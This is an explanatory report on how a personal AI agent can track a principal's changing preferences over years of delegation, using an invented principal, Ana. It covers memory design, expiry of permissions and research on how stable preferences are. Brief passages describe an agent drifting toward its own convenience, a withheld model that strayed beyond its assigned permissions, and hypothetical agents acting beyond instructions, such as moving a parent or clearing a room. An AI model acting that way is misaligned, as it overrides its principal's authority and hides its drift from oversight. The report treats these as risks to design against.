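# How an AI agent should handle changes in its principal's preferences over years of delegation

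## What a delegation of several years involves and what can change in it

A personal AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for one person. It can read and send mail, compare prices, and make and pay for bookings, much of this while the person is doing something else. The person it acts for is the *principal*, a term law and economics also use for anyone who acts through an attorney, a broker or an employee. In a *delegation*, the principal hands over a whole area of decisions, sets the terms, and does not expect to hear about every step. Booking one flight on request is a task, while booking all of someone's flights for ten years is a delegation. Over those ten years, the person may stop wanting what she asked for at the start.

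An agent in that position needs a way to notice that its instructions no longer fit and a rule for what to do then. This is partly a technical problem of how to store, date and revise what the agent has learned about the person. It is also an ethical problem, because an agent that updates a person's instructions for her is deciding which of her wishes count.

This report uses an invented principal, Ana, as its running example. She is 46 and delegates three areas of her life to an agent for ten years. With her household money, the agent pays the bills, keeps three months of expenses in reserve and moves $300 a month into a retirement account. For travel, it buys the cheapest fare, even if that means a long connection. It also arranges the carers, appointments and repairs that let her father keep living in his own home. Ana wants this because she believes children owe their parents care at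 home.

What she told the agent on the first day, together with whatever it has inferred since, makes up the *preference record*: what the agent has stored about what the principal wants, with the date and source of each entry. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, define an always-on agent by its dependence on such stored material. The agent need not run every second; it is enough that something it kept from earlier sessions shapes, or authorizes, what it does next. They propose six properties to check for every stored item, and an entry such as "cheapest fare, even with a connection" shows what each one means:

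- Authority: whether the entry lets the agent buy the ticket or only propose it.
- Scope: whether it covers Ana's own trips or her father's as well.
- Mutability: whether the agent may revise it.
- Provenance: whether Ana stated it or the agent inferred it from three bookings, and when.
- Recoverability: whether anyone can undo what the agent did on the strength of it.
- Actionability: whether it is evidence about her taste or a rule to execute.

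### Circumstances, priorities and values

In a *circumstance change*, the facts of the principal's life change, so the same goals require different actions. For example, Ana's employer cuts her salary by a quarter. She still wants the bills paid and the reserve intact, so the $300 transfer should shrink or stop.

In a *priority change* the principal keeps the same goals but weighs them differently. Ana has always liked to save both money and time. Suppose she can visit her brother on a connecting flight that costs $200 and takes eight hours, or on a direct flight that costs $320 and takes three. If she values an hour of her time at *v* dollars, the full cost is 200 + 8*v* for the connecting flight and 320 + 3*v* for the direct one, so the direct flight is better for her when *v* is above 24. At age 46 she values an hour at about $10, and the connecting flight is better, at $280 against $350.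 At 51 the fares and her salary are the same, but time now matters more to her than money. She values an hour at $40, and the direct flight is better, at $440 against $520.

In a *value change*, the goals or standards themselves change. For example, Ana stops believing that children owe their parents care at home. She may love her father as much as before and spend as much on him, but she no longer rules out a nursing home regardless of its quality. Reweighing money against time would not produce the same result.

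These kinds of change can be hard to tell apart. If Ana's salary falls, each dollar matters more to her, so she may go back to cheap connecting flights, which looks like a change in priorities. A rough test is whether the old instruction would suit her again if her old circumstances returned. If a raise would put her back on direct flights, only her circumstances changed.

The same request can come from any of these kinds of change, and the best response depends on which one occurred. Suppose that in year six Ana asks the agent for nursing home prices. If the cause is her salary, the most useful reply may be a subsidy or a cheaper carer, and the agent should keep the home-care plan ready to resume. If she has run out of free evenings, more paid hours at her father's home might serve her better than moving him. If she has dropped the old conviction, neither reply addresses her reason for asking,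 and the agent should also review other entries that rested on that conviction, such as the money set aside for a stairlift.

### Moods, corrected beliefs and changes in the agent

After a missed connection and a night in an airport, Ana writes that she will never change planes again. A week later she picks a cheap fare with a connection, so her message reflected a mood. She could have written the same sentence if her priorities had changed, and only what happens afterwards shows which it was.

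A corrected belief is easier to confuse with a change of values. Ana had asked for a particular care agency because she thought its staff were trained nurses. She learns that they are not and asks for another agency. Her standards haven't changed; she was wrong about a fact. The agency's name in the record is now out of date, but she still wants trained nurses, and an agent that stored only the name has to start over without knowing that.

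*Preference drift* is a lasting gap between what the principal now wants and what the record contains, whatever its cause. A recorded preference that she no longer holds is a *stale preference*. Priority changes, value changes and corrected beliefs can all cause drift. A circumstance change causes drift when the record contains an action ("move $300") where it should contain a goal. A mood does not cause drift, because it passes before updating the record would be useful.

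The agent can also change while Ana's wishes and her record stay the same. For example, it might begin to favor the airline whose website is easiest for it to use. Ding and colleagues describe one way this can happen, in which an agent derives a routine from one success and later repeats it in a situation where it no longer fits. Another is a change of model. A ten-year delegation will probably outlast many models, and a new model may act differently on the same record. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, then its newest model; a safety executive explained that the model fell slightly short of the company's standard for keeping to its assigned tasks and permissions. To find this kind of drift, someone has to compare the agent's recent actions with the record, because asking Ana whether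 her wishes have changed would not reveal it.

### What the years add

An agent's records can go out of date without showing it. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because it "retrieves more strongly". An agent typically looks for the notes that best match a request, and an old, firmly worded note about flights may match better than something Ana said in passing yesterday. Giving every note the same expiry date would not solve this, because, as *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes, a person's preferences change at different rates.

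The principal probably pays less attention over time. Ana may well read every confirmation in the first month, but she is unlikely to by the fourth year, since she delegated in large part to avoid having to look. An *override*, in which the principal reverses or corrects something the agent did or proposed, is one of the clearest signs that an entry is out of date. When Ana stops reading, the overrides stop too, and the agent cannot tell from her silence whether she is content or has not noticed a mistake.

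Meanwhile the agent's choices accumulate. An outdated hotel preference spoils one weekend, but an outdated instruction to move $300 a month into a retirement account puts away $10,800 over three years that Ana might have preferred to spend on her father. Some choices also make later ones harder. By year five her father's home has a stairlift, the agency has a long contract, and he is fond of one of the carers, so switching to another arrangement is more difficult than it would have been at the start. The agent's choices may also have changed what Ana wants by then.

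An agent would fail Ana if it always obeyed her latest message, or if it followed her first instructions forever. In year three, after a bad phone call late at night, she writes, "I can't do this any more, find him a home." An agent that obeys the latest message gives the carers notice and pays a deposit before she wakes up and regrets it. In year seven she writes almost the same words after months of calm talk with her brother about what children owe their parents. An agent that holds to the first day's instructions renews the carers' contract anyway.

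Obeying the latest message is a natural default for software. In an example from *Agentic Memory* (2026), a trained agent changes a stored preference from 60-minute to 120-minute study sessions as soon as the user asks, then clears the obsolete history from its memory when the user later confirms that the longer sessions work well. This is sensible for study sessions, where a mistake wastes an hour, but it would be reckless for a father's home, and clearing the history would also remove the evidence that Ana had held the opposite view for years. *TransMem* (2026) instead stores each update as a record of the transition, so that the agent can tell a user's current state from the one it replaced. The method earned the best overall scores on two text benchmarks of personal memory. Such a record would show the agent that Ana had reversed herself, but the agent would still have to work out whether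 she meant it.

### Personal agents with lasting memory in late 2026

Agents that could take on even part of Ana's delegation reached the public in the autumn of 2026. Meta announced Muse on September 8, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that pursues long-term goals after the user closes the app and acts on details the user mentioned only once. It asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, keeps a full audit trail, and forgets specific things on request.

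OpenAI followed on September 29 with "dots". OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) call them always-on agents that make progress between conversations. The user sets a goal, connects apps and defines what the dot may do on its own. CBS News lists travel arrangements and budgeting among the tasks. Google has a comparable agent, Gemini Spark, which works around the clock across Google's services, according to Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI*.

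Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on October 21 for subscribers in the United States who join a waitlist. According to Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked?*, Duet shows the proposed action and waits before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. It is not allowed to trade securities or transfer money between accounts, even with the user's permission, so it could not make Ana's monthly transfer. Anthropic also acknowledges that the agent can misjudge urgency and is less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*.

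By early November 2026, Muse had been on the market for two months, dots for a little over five weeks, and Duet for about two weeks.

The memory behind these products is older. ChatGPT has kept saved memories since April 2024, so a preference record there can be about two and a half years old. OpenAI rebuilt the system in April 2025 and again in June 2026. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the second rebuild, says that the original saved memories tended to go stale and lists "multi-year time horizons" among the problems the new design should solve. A background process now reviews past chats and rewrites what the system remembers. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives results from OpenAI's own tests, in which long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. Adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, which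 means the system still failed to follow a known preference more than a quarter of the time.

Claude's Pro and Max plans got memory more recently, in October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). In July 2026, Anthropic replaced the daily summary with separate entries that Claude updates during conversations. These entries are now short files that the user can read, edit or delete, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

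Most of what the developers say about staying current concerns changes in circumstances. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" when the trip ends. In Anthropic's, a project deadline moves to September. Neither company describes how its system would handle a user who had changed her mind about what she owes her father. Anthropic's default settings may even exclude the relevant facts, because Claude's memory leaves out topics such as health or beliefs unless the user turns them on. Duet takes over the memory of the user's Claude account, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*. The default protects privacy, but an agent for Ana might well start without her father's diagnosis or her reason for keeping him at home, which it would need to arrange his care.

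A principal also cannot always inspect the whole record. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the memory summary is a high-level view and may omit details. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact but leaves its source in place, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory that came from it. Ana could correct every line she sees, and the agent could still act on an outdated preference.

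Researchers aim for longer periods than they have tested. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes personalization over "days, months, or even years". *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) introduces MemPABench, a test environment in which a user's preferences differ by context and change after events. The paper tested four memory systems and four language models, and found current memory insufficient for reliable adaptation. *TransMem* leaves longer periods of deployment to future work.

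No known study follows one principal and one AI agent over several years, and no study of Muse, dots or Duet in public use could yet cover more than about two months. Claims about year seven of Ana's delegation therefore have to rest on research that followed people over many years and on experience with human agents such as financial advisers and attorneys.

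## How much people's preferences change over months and years

Before an agent has any sign that Ana's preferences have changed, it needs a base rate for how often people change preferences of a given kind over a given length of time. It will dismiss a real reversal as a mood if it expects too little change, and repeatedly discard instructions that still hold if it expects too much. Psychologists and economists have repeatedly asked the same people the same questions, in some cases for up to 15 years. Their results range from near-constancy over years to large changes within two weeks, partly because some preferences are more stable than others and partly because researchers measured them in different ways.

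### Thirteen weeks of everyday preferences

The figures closest to an assistant's daily work come from *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), which mainly tests whether language models notice that a user has changed. To make their simulated users change at a realistic rate, the researchers surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings.

At every survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from food to risk-taking, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, then listed and rated six of their preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later they reported whether the event had happened and rated the six again. Suppose a participant plans her first hiking holiday. She rates early mornings 2 and hard exercise 3 before the holiday, and 5 and 6 afterwards. Two of her six ratings moved by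 three points, so the researchers count the holiday as an event that changed her preferences.

The rule for a preference change is that two to five of the six ratings must move by at least three points. Of 470 events that had happened or were under way, 17.5% met it (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average. The share of events that meet the rule depends heavily on the threshold. It is 69.6% at one point, 45.7% at two points and 6.6% at four points. Three points suits a simulator whose users switch to clearly different tastes, but the data don't establish it as the threshold for a preference change.

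It would be a mistake to read 17.5% as a yearly rate or to scale it up into one. Compounding it over the 26 two-week periods in a year gives a 99% chance of at least one such change, as if no preference record could survive a year. But participants picked the six preferences because they thought the event might affect them, so the figure doesn't describe preferences in general. Even among those six, large moves were uncommon. About 82 events qualified, with 2.61 large moves each on average, which comes to roughly 214 of 2,820 ratings, or 8%. (Events with only one large move, or with six, would add something to that.)

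A second rating after two weeks also can't show whether the new preference lasted. If someone had surveyed Ana the morning after her night in the airport, her fury about connecting flights would have looked like a large change, even if it soon faded. Participants kept rating the same preferences in later surveys, so the data could show whether changes lasted, but the paper reports only the two-week comparison.

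People also give different answers to the same question without changing their preferences. Suppose nobody's preferences changed, but each rating had a 13% chance of moving three points or more because of inattention, tiredness or a different reading of the question. If the six ratings moved independently, about 18% of events would still meet the rule. Those events would average about 2.2 large moves each, fewer than the 2.61 in the survey, so the observed moves cluster more than independent noise would. A new experience could cause that clustering, but so could a bad mood on the day of the survey or a participant who clicked at random.

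Events that were delayed or cancelled would make a useful comparison. Someone who planned a trip and then cancelled it has still chosen six preferences and rated them twice, two weeks apart. If large moves in the ratings followed cancelled trips as often as completed ones, there would be no reason to think the trips caused any of them. Participants reported which events they had delayed or cancelled, but Li and colleagues excluded those events from the calculation and report no comparison. The 17.5% is therefore a measure of what followed the events, and how much of it the events caused is unknown. The researchers have released the data, so others can run the comparison, although cancelling a holiday may well change someone's ratings too.

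Ana would have been unusual in this group. At least 159 of the 160 participants were under 40, 158 had a bachelor's or master's degree, 128 were single, and 139 worked in data annotation or AI training. Middle-aged people are more stable than young people on some measures, so the rate for a 46-year-old may be lower.

### Risk and patience over years

Studies that run for years usually report *rank-order stability*, the correlation between people's scores at two dates. It equals 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, even if everyone has changed. If all of an agent's users became one point more cautious, the correlation would still be 1, but the agent's records of them would all be out of date.

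*Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2018) reviews this evidence for risk and concludes that a person's attitude to risk is moderately stable, but not enough to support the usual assumption in economics that it never changes. It shifts over the life cycle and after economic crises or natural disasters, and varies briefly with stress and emotion. The paper suggests treating a preference as a distribution with a fairly stable mean. What Ana says on a bad day is then one draw from the distribution, and the agent should try to estimate the mean. A 2015 review by Chuang and Schechter also found moderate stability over time, according to *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?*.

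Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, assembled data from 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. Some measures ask people how willing they are to take risks, some ask how often they do risky things such as drinking, and some have them choose between lotteries. They estimated each measure's reliability, the share of the variation between people that is not random error. Reliability was 0.61 for stated willingness, 0.60 for reported habits and only 0.25 for lotteries and similar tasks. Among habits, it ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for questions about ethical conduct.

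Correlations between surveys fell substantially as the time between them grew, and people's stated willingness to take risks was most stable in middle age. The different measures of risk preference correlated only weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average. An agent that gauged Ana's appetite for risk from a questionnaire one year and from a handful of investment choices the next could therefore record a large change when she had not changed at all.

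It is possible to separate error from real change with enough surveys of the same people. Salamanca (2018), in *The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences*, does this with up to 15 years of answers from a Dutch household survey. His model has two parts:

- measured preference now = true preference now + measurement error
- true preference now = *α* × true preference at the previous survey + the effect of personal characteristics + a shock

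An *α* of 1 means the true preference carries over in full. Salamanca rejects that value for risk aversion but not for patience. But both change so slowly that he considers them stable over a few years. More than 30% of the variation in his measures is error.

In a hypothetical case, a preference has an *α* of 0.98 per year, and 30% of the variation in survey answers is error. If the spread of answers stays the same, two surveys *k* years apart will correlate at about 0.7 × 0.98^*k*, which is 0.69 after one year and 0.57 after ten. Almost all of the one-year correlation's shortfall from 1 comes from error, though someone looking at the raw figure would think people had changed a good deal. The slow decline from 0.69 to 0.57 reflects real change.

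Salamanca also finds that personal characteristics predict people's levels of caution and patience much better than they predict changes in those levels. An agent could therefore use what it knows about Ana to make a fair guess at how cautious she is, but those facts would be little help in predicting when she will become more cautious.

### Values and personality

Ana's conviction about home care is closer to a basic value than to a taste for risk. Much research on values uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, which includes tradition, security, achievement and benevolence. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) questioned 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, at four-year intervals. Rank-order stability averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. On average, participants came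 to care more about power, other people's welfare, tradition, conformity and security, and less about achievement.

A correlation of 0.69 is compatible with large individual changes. If the scores are equally spread out at both dates, the standard deviation of individual change, including measurement error, is √(2 × (1 − 0.69)), or 0.79, times the standard deviation between people. The researchers also compared how each person ordered the ten values from one survey to the next, which is closer to what an agent needs to know. For a quarter of participants, this correlation was no higher than 0.45 over the first interval and 0.61 over the second.

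Across four longitudinal studies, *The Structure of Value Change* found that compatible values tend to change in the same direction and conflicting values in opposite directions. If tradition comes to matter less to Ana, the agent has some reason to also check entries based on conformity or security.

*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies and measured change with Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The overall figure was 0.33, but the studies differed so much that Pop and David reject it as a global estimate. War and terrorist attacks were associated with the largest change in the group of values covering tradition, conformity and security (0.94), followed by regional economic upheaval (0.79). Each of those two figures is based on two or three samples.

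For the same group of values, the passage of time without a specific event was associated with a change of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for education and 0.22 for emigration. An agent that reviewed Ana's values only after big events would miss gradual changes.

However, these numbers may be too high. Pop and David looked for change in either direction, and every pooled effect they report is positive, even for groups of values that are opposed in Schwartz's theory. If the calculation ignores whether a value rose or fell, random ups and downs cannot cancel out, which raises the averages. The events they list also don't include a parent's illness or death, the events most likely to matter in Ana's case.

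Personality traits such as extraversion are somewhat more stable than attitudes to risk, according to Bagaïni and colleagues. In *Stability and change of personality across the life course* (2011), Specht, Egloff and Schmukle followed 14,718 Germans over four years. Four of the five main traits were most stable between the ages of 40 and 60. Personality changed after some major events, but it also predicted which events people would go through. Divorced people, for example, may have differed from married people before they divorced, so comparing the two groups could overstate the effect of divorce.

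### Wishes about medical treatment

Medical wishes closely resemble standing instructions, because people often write them down years before anyone acts on them. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies, 24 of which had usable figures on stability. In 17 of these, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Wishes to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive one, and people who had planned their care in advance changed their wishes less. The review found no consistent link between changes in health and changes in wishes. A decline in health is a good reason to ask someone again, but it doesn't show that she has changed her mind.

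The rate also depends on what researchers count as change. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, a systematic review of studies published after 2014, defines instability as at least one change during a study. Under that definition, a study that interviews patients six times tends to find more instability than one that interviews them twice, even if the patients are equally steady. The research also covers a narrow group of people. According to *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, most studies cover white older adults who live in the community in North America or Europe. All but one asked participants to rate wishes the researchers had written in advance, so a participant who came to want something not on the list could not have reported it.

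### Why people cannot announce their changes in advance

It would be convenient if Ana could tell the agent on the first day how her wishes will change. People are poor at this. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection bias in predicting future utility*, argue that people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. In the simplest version of their model, a person's forecast lies between the truth and her current taste:

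forecast = (1 − *b*) × actual future value + *b* × current value

Here *b* ranges from 0, for a perfect forecast, to 1, for someone who assumes she will never change. Suppose Ana values her time at $10 an hour at 46 and will value it at $40 at 51. With a *b* of 0.6, she predicts at 46 that the future value will be 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 10, or $22. She correctly predicts a rise, but direct flights are worth their price to her only once her time is worth $24 an hour, so she tells the agent to keep booking connections.

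For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, or how much they would change in the next ten. People of all ages reported more past change than they predicted for the future. The illusion also affected what people would pay for concerts. On average, they would pay $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years, but only $80 to see a band today that had been their favorite ten years ago.

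"The End of History Illusion" mainly compared how much people expected to change over the next decade with how much people ten years older remembered changing over the past one. The expected change was smaller, but this could be because people exaggerate how much they have changed. For personality, the paper checked this against a survey that had measured the same people twice, about a decade apart, and concluded that at least part of the error was in the predictions. Exaggerated memories are harder to rule out for values and tastes.

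Another objection is that predicting no change can be sensible. Suppose Ana rates foreign travel at 4 out of 7 and thinks she is equally likely to be at 2 or at 6 in ten years. Her best single guess is 4. She will be wrong by two points either way, and the predictions of a large group of people like her will look much too flat, even though they all expect to change. The same problem affects the HorizonBench survey, in which participants predicted their own later ratings. Li and colleagues suggest testing for projection bias by checking whether the forecasts are flatter than the ratings that followed, but they report no result. Flatter forecasts could come from sensible uncertainty as well as from bias. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask participants how likely they think each future rating is.

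The agent is in much the same position whichever explanation is right. If Ana says on the first day that she will always want her father at home, that is good evidence of what she wants at 46 and much weaker evidence of what she will want at 53.

### Stability by type of preference

The studies use different measures, so the figures in this table do not form a single scale.

| Type of preference | How stable | Period | Evidence |
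|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday preferences tied to a planned event | Large moves in two to five of six ratings after 17.5% of events | Two weeks | Li and colleagues: 160 people, nearly all under 40, no comparison with cancelled events |
| Stated willingness to take risks | Moderate: reliability of 0.61, with correlations that fall over time | Months to years | Bagaïni and colleagues: 33 long-running surveys |
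| Risk-taking in lotteries and similar tasks | Hard to tell: reliability of 0.25 | Mostly shorter intervals | Bagaïni and colleagues |
| Risk aversion and patience, corrected for error | High: very slow change | Up to 15 years | Salamanca: one Dutch survey |
| Basic values | Moderate to high: correlations of 0.69 and 0.77 | Two intervals of four years | Vecchione and colleagues: 270 people in their twenties at the start |
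| Values of tradition, conformity and security, with or without a major event | Average change of 0.46 standard deviations with time alone, and 0.22 to 0.94 with events | Varies by study | Pop and David: 35 studies with very different results |
| Personality traits | Somewhat higher than attitudes to risk, with a peak in middle age for most traits | Four years | Specht and colleagues: 14,718 Germans |
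| Wishes about medical treatment | More than 70% of wishes unchanged in 17 of 24 studies | Varies by study | Auriemma and colleagues: a review from 2014 |

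## Setting the terms at the start: what to record, what expires and what binds the later person

Ana cannot reliably predict on the first day how her wishes will change, so the record she and the agent make that day has to be easy to revise. An entry that contains only an instruction is hard to revise because it doesn't show when the instruction has stopped making sense.

### One entry in full

Ding and colleagues model a stored item as eight fields: the content, a timestamp, and the six properties introduced earlier, such as authority and scope. They note that most memory systems represent only the content explicitly. Ana's agent would need two fields beyond these eight, one for the reason behind an instruction and one for the events that should reopen it. With those added, the entry about her father might look like this on the first day:

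| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Keep Dad in his own home." |
| Reason | "Children owe their parents care at home." |
| Source | Ana's own words during setup; the agent inferred none of it |
| Date | First day of the delegation, when Ana was 46 |
| Scope | Her father's care, but not his money or anyone else's care |
| Authority | The agent may book and pay for carers, appointments and repairs up to $500 each. It must ask before it signs a contract longer than three months, dismisses an agency or arranges a move |
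| Conditions | Care costs Ana less than $2,500 a month, and her father is safe alone at night |
| Expiry | Authority to make new arrangements ends after 12 months unless Ana renews it. Existing visits and payments continue |
| Reopening events | A fall, a hospital stay or a new diagnosis; a change in Ana's income; her father asks to move; Ana questions the reason |
| Force | Ana can change the entry at any time, but the agent waits ten days before acting on a request to move him |
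| Dependent entries | Savings for a stairlift; the care agency's contract |

If a condition fails, the instruction no longer covers the situation, so at $2,600 a month the agent has to ask Ana for a new one. A reopening event, such as a fall, leaves the instruction in force, so the carers keep coming while the agent asks Ana whether she still wants the same arrangement.

The entry keeps Ana's own words because a paraphrase can change her meaning. If the agent had written "Ana is against nursing homes", it would have recorded a stronger view than she expressed, and a year later nobody could tell from the entry that she had said something weaker.

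The reason matters most when something happens that the principal did not foresee, because an agent without it can only apply the instruction literally or guess. Suppose Ana's brother offers their father a room in his house. Her instruction to "keep Dad in his own home" rules this out if read literally. If she gave it because children owe their parents care at home, the offer may suit her very well. If she gave it because her father loves his garden, it probably doesn't. If she gave it because nursing homes cost too much, the room is an inexpensive option, and a cheap nursing home would also be worth mentioning.

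Recording Ana's reasons carries a risk, because the agent can use them to justify going beyond her instructions. If she recorded that "children owe their parents care at home", the agent might conclude that her father should move in with her, and it might start clearing her spare room. It is safer for the agent to use her reasons to decide when to ask her. Asking also helps because the reason she gave may be incomplete, or may sound better than the real one.

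People won't fill in 11 fields for a small, reversible matter such as a preferred hotel pillow. For these, the instruction, source and date may be enough, and the agent can fill in the rest by default. The full entry is worth the trouble when a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo.

### What should expire

A record of Ana's wishes and a permission to act on them can both go out of date, but they should expire differently. A five-year-old note that Ana prefers morning flights is still some evidence of what she likes, but an equally old permission to spend her money is more dangerous because the agent can use it without learning anything new about her. Ding and colleagues propose that authority may narrow over time but must never silently widen again, and that an expired permission cannot justify an action.

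Payment systems for agents already use expiry dates. The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by AI agents, uses signed permissions called mandates. A user who will be absent at the time of purchase signs an open mandate that sets constraints, such as a price limit. The agent later assembles a specific purchase and signs for it with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check the purchase against the constraints. The specification recommends, but does not require, that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent could have finished its task. It requires that the software that collects the user's consent contain no language model, so that the agent cannot write its own permission.

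Permission to buy a plane ticket can expire "as soon as the task is done", but a ten-year delegation has no final step, so someone has to choose an expiry date and decide what happens when it passes. If every permission in Ana's entry stopped after 12 months, a missed renewal email would leave her father without carers. The entry therefore lets existing visits continue and stops only new commitments. For the retirement transfers, it could be better to stop existing payments too if Ana doesn't renew the permission, because the $300 would stay in her current account, where she can still move it herself. Each entry needs both a date and a fallback, and the fallback should be the one that does the least damage if Ana isn't paying attention.

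### Keeping, overwriting or retiring old entries

When Ana changes an instruction, the agent has to do something with the old one. Memory systems handle this in three main ways:

- Append: the system adds the new entry and leaves the old one in use, so a search for "flights" may return both "cheapest fare" and "direct only".
- Overwrite: the new entry replaces the old one, and the history is gone.
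- Retire: the system moves the old entry to an archive. The agent no longer consults it when it books, but it can still look up what Ana used to want.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested a system of the third kind. It files each piece of evidence under a key, which is the subject (Ana's flights), with a value, which is the current claim about it (cheapest fare). Later evidence with the same key either supports the value or conflicts with it. With *s* supporting and *f* conflicting observations, the system estimates the chance that the entry still holds as

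(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

It retires the entry if this falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the entry has been right in fewer than 34% of recent cases after at least three. It proposes a new entry once it has three pieces of evidence for a different value.

Suppose Ana has happily taken ten connecting flights and then starts wanting direct ones. The estimate starts at 11/12, or 0.92, and would fall below 0.3 only after 25 contrary trips. The rule about recent cases makes the system usable, because two contrary trips are enough if "recent" means the last three trips.

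In the main test, a simple program chose tools for 160 tasks in four phases of 40. In the third phase the correct tool changed without notice. Zhou and colleagues ran this 50 times and also repeated it with real files. They report these success rates for the phase after the change:

| Memory | Simulated tasks | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| Append | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Overwrite | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 |
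| TEPA (retire) | 0.950 | 0.950 |

An agent that kept using its old entries did worse than an agent with no memory. Most of TEPA's remaining mistakes came right after the change, before enough contrary evidence had built up.

Zhou and colleagues also derive when an outdated entry should make memory worse than none. Let *ξ* be the probability that a search returns the outdated entry, *η* the probability that the agent then follows it, and *b* the benefit of the entries that are still correct. Keeping the outdated entry adds at least *ξη* to the error rate, so the agent does better without memory when *ξη* is greater than *b*. If Ana's old note on flights turns up in 80% of searches and the agent follows it in half of those cases, at least 40% of bookings go wrong because of it, and the rest of the record would have to improve her bookings by at least 40 percentage points to make up for that.

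Overwriting did as badly as appending in this test because the overwriting system saved a new entry only after a success, and its outdated entry kept steering it away from the choices that would have succeeded. A travel agent would have the same problem if it learned only from the bookings Ana accepted and never offered her a direct flight.

Overwriting does much better when someone states the new fact outright. On a benchmark of simple factual updates, overwriting and TEPA both scored 0.890, while appending scored 0.583. If Ana tells the agent she now wants direct flights, deleting the old entry would give it the right answer next time. The archive is still useful because it preserves the evidence of her earlier view and lets the agent restore the old entry if she returns to it.

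An agent like Ana's may not score 0.950, because no people took part and, in the tool tests, fixed programs rather than language models made the choices. In a separate test with simulated user preferences, a version of TEPA that checks each update before adopting it scored 0.872 after the reversal, while an agent with no memory scored 0.837. Over the whole test, the two were statistically indistinguishable. The user's latest feedback already contained the right answer, so a good memory could add little. Appending still did great harm, with a score of 0.138.

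The system also depends on filing evidence under the right key. An agent could file "I can't do this any more" under Ana's father's care, her evenings or her job. When the researchers scrambled 20% of the keys, the score in the simulated tool test fell from 0.950 to 0.777. In the longest histories Zhou and colleagues tried, TEPA scored 0.000 while appending scored 0.350. They attribute this to the difficulty of selecting the right material from so much text.

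A bigger difficulty for Ana is that a rule that counts evidence only works for repeated choices. She might fly often enough to contradict a travel entry three times in a year, but her father will probably move only once. The agent can't learn from a series of minor mistakes that the home-care entry is out of date, so it has to rely on the entry's reason and reopening events.

### Changing everything that depended on an entry

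An agent may retire the right entry but keep what it derived from that entry. If Ana no longer believes her father must stay at home, the savings goal for the stairlift stops making sense, and so does a monthly summary that calls her "committed to home care". Ding and colleagues find that memory systems treat an update as a local edit and rarely re-examine the summaries, skills and commitments that came from the old value. Deletion can also be incomplete. Some systems only lower an old item's priority, so the right search can still find it. Others delete the visible note but keep the summaries built from it.

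The survey sorted 435 research works by the operations they touch. It found that 269 cover retrieving stored material and 200 cover writing it, while 127 cover updating, 66 cover forgetting and 27 cover *rollback*, or undoing the effects of a bad entry. Ding and colleagues describe the collection as a map of the field, not a complete census. A work can also count as touching an operation without doing it well. Still, researchers have put more effort into giving agents memories than into correcting those memories.

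The 27 works on rollback cover three different tasks. The first, restoring an earlier note, is easy. The second, reversing a half-finished job such as a trip with the flight booked but not the hotel, takes more work. The third is undoing effects outside the computer, some of which cannot be undone. For example, once Ana's father's house is sold, correcting the record won't bring it back. The field for dependent entries in Ana's record helps with the first two tasks because it lists what else the agent should check. For effects that cannot be undone, the only protection is the requirement that the agent ask first.

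### Instructions meant to bind

Ana may want some instructions to be hard to change. A *binding instruction* is one that the principal intends the agent to follow even if she later asks it not to. This arrangement is usually called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens' song, and told them to ignore any order to release him.

Psychiatry has the closest real equivalent, the *self-binding directive*, in which a person with a severe episodic illness consents in advance to compulsory treatment during a future crisis, even if she refuses it then. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*).

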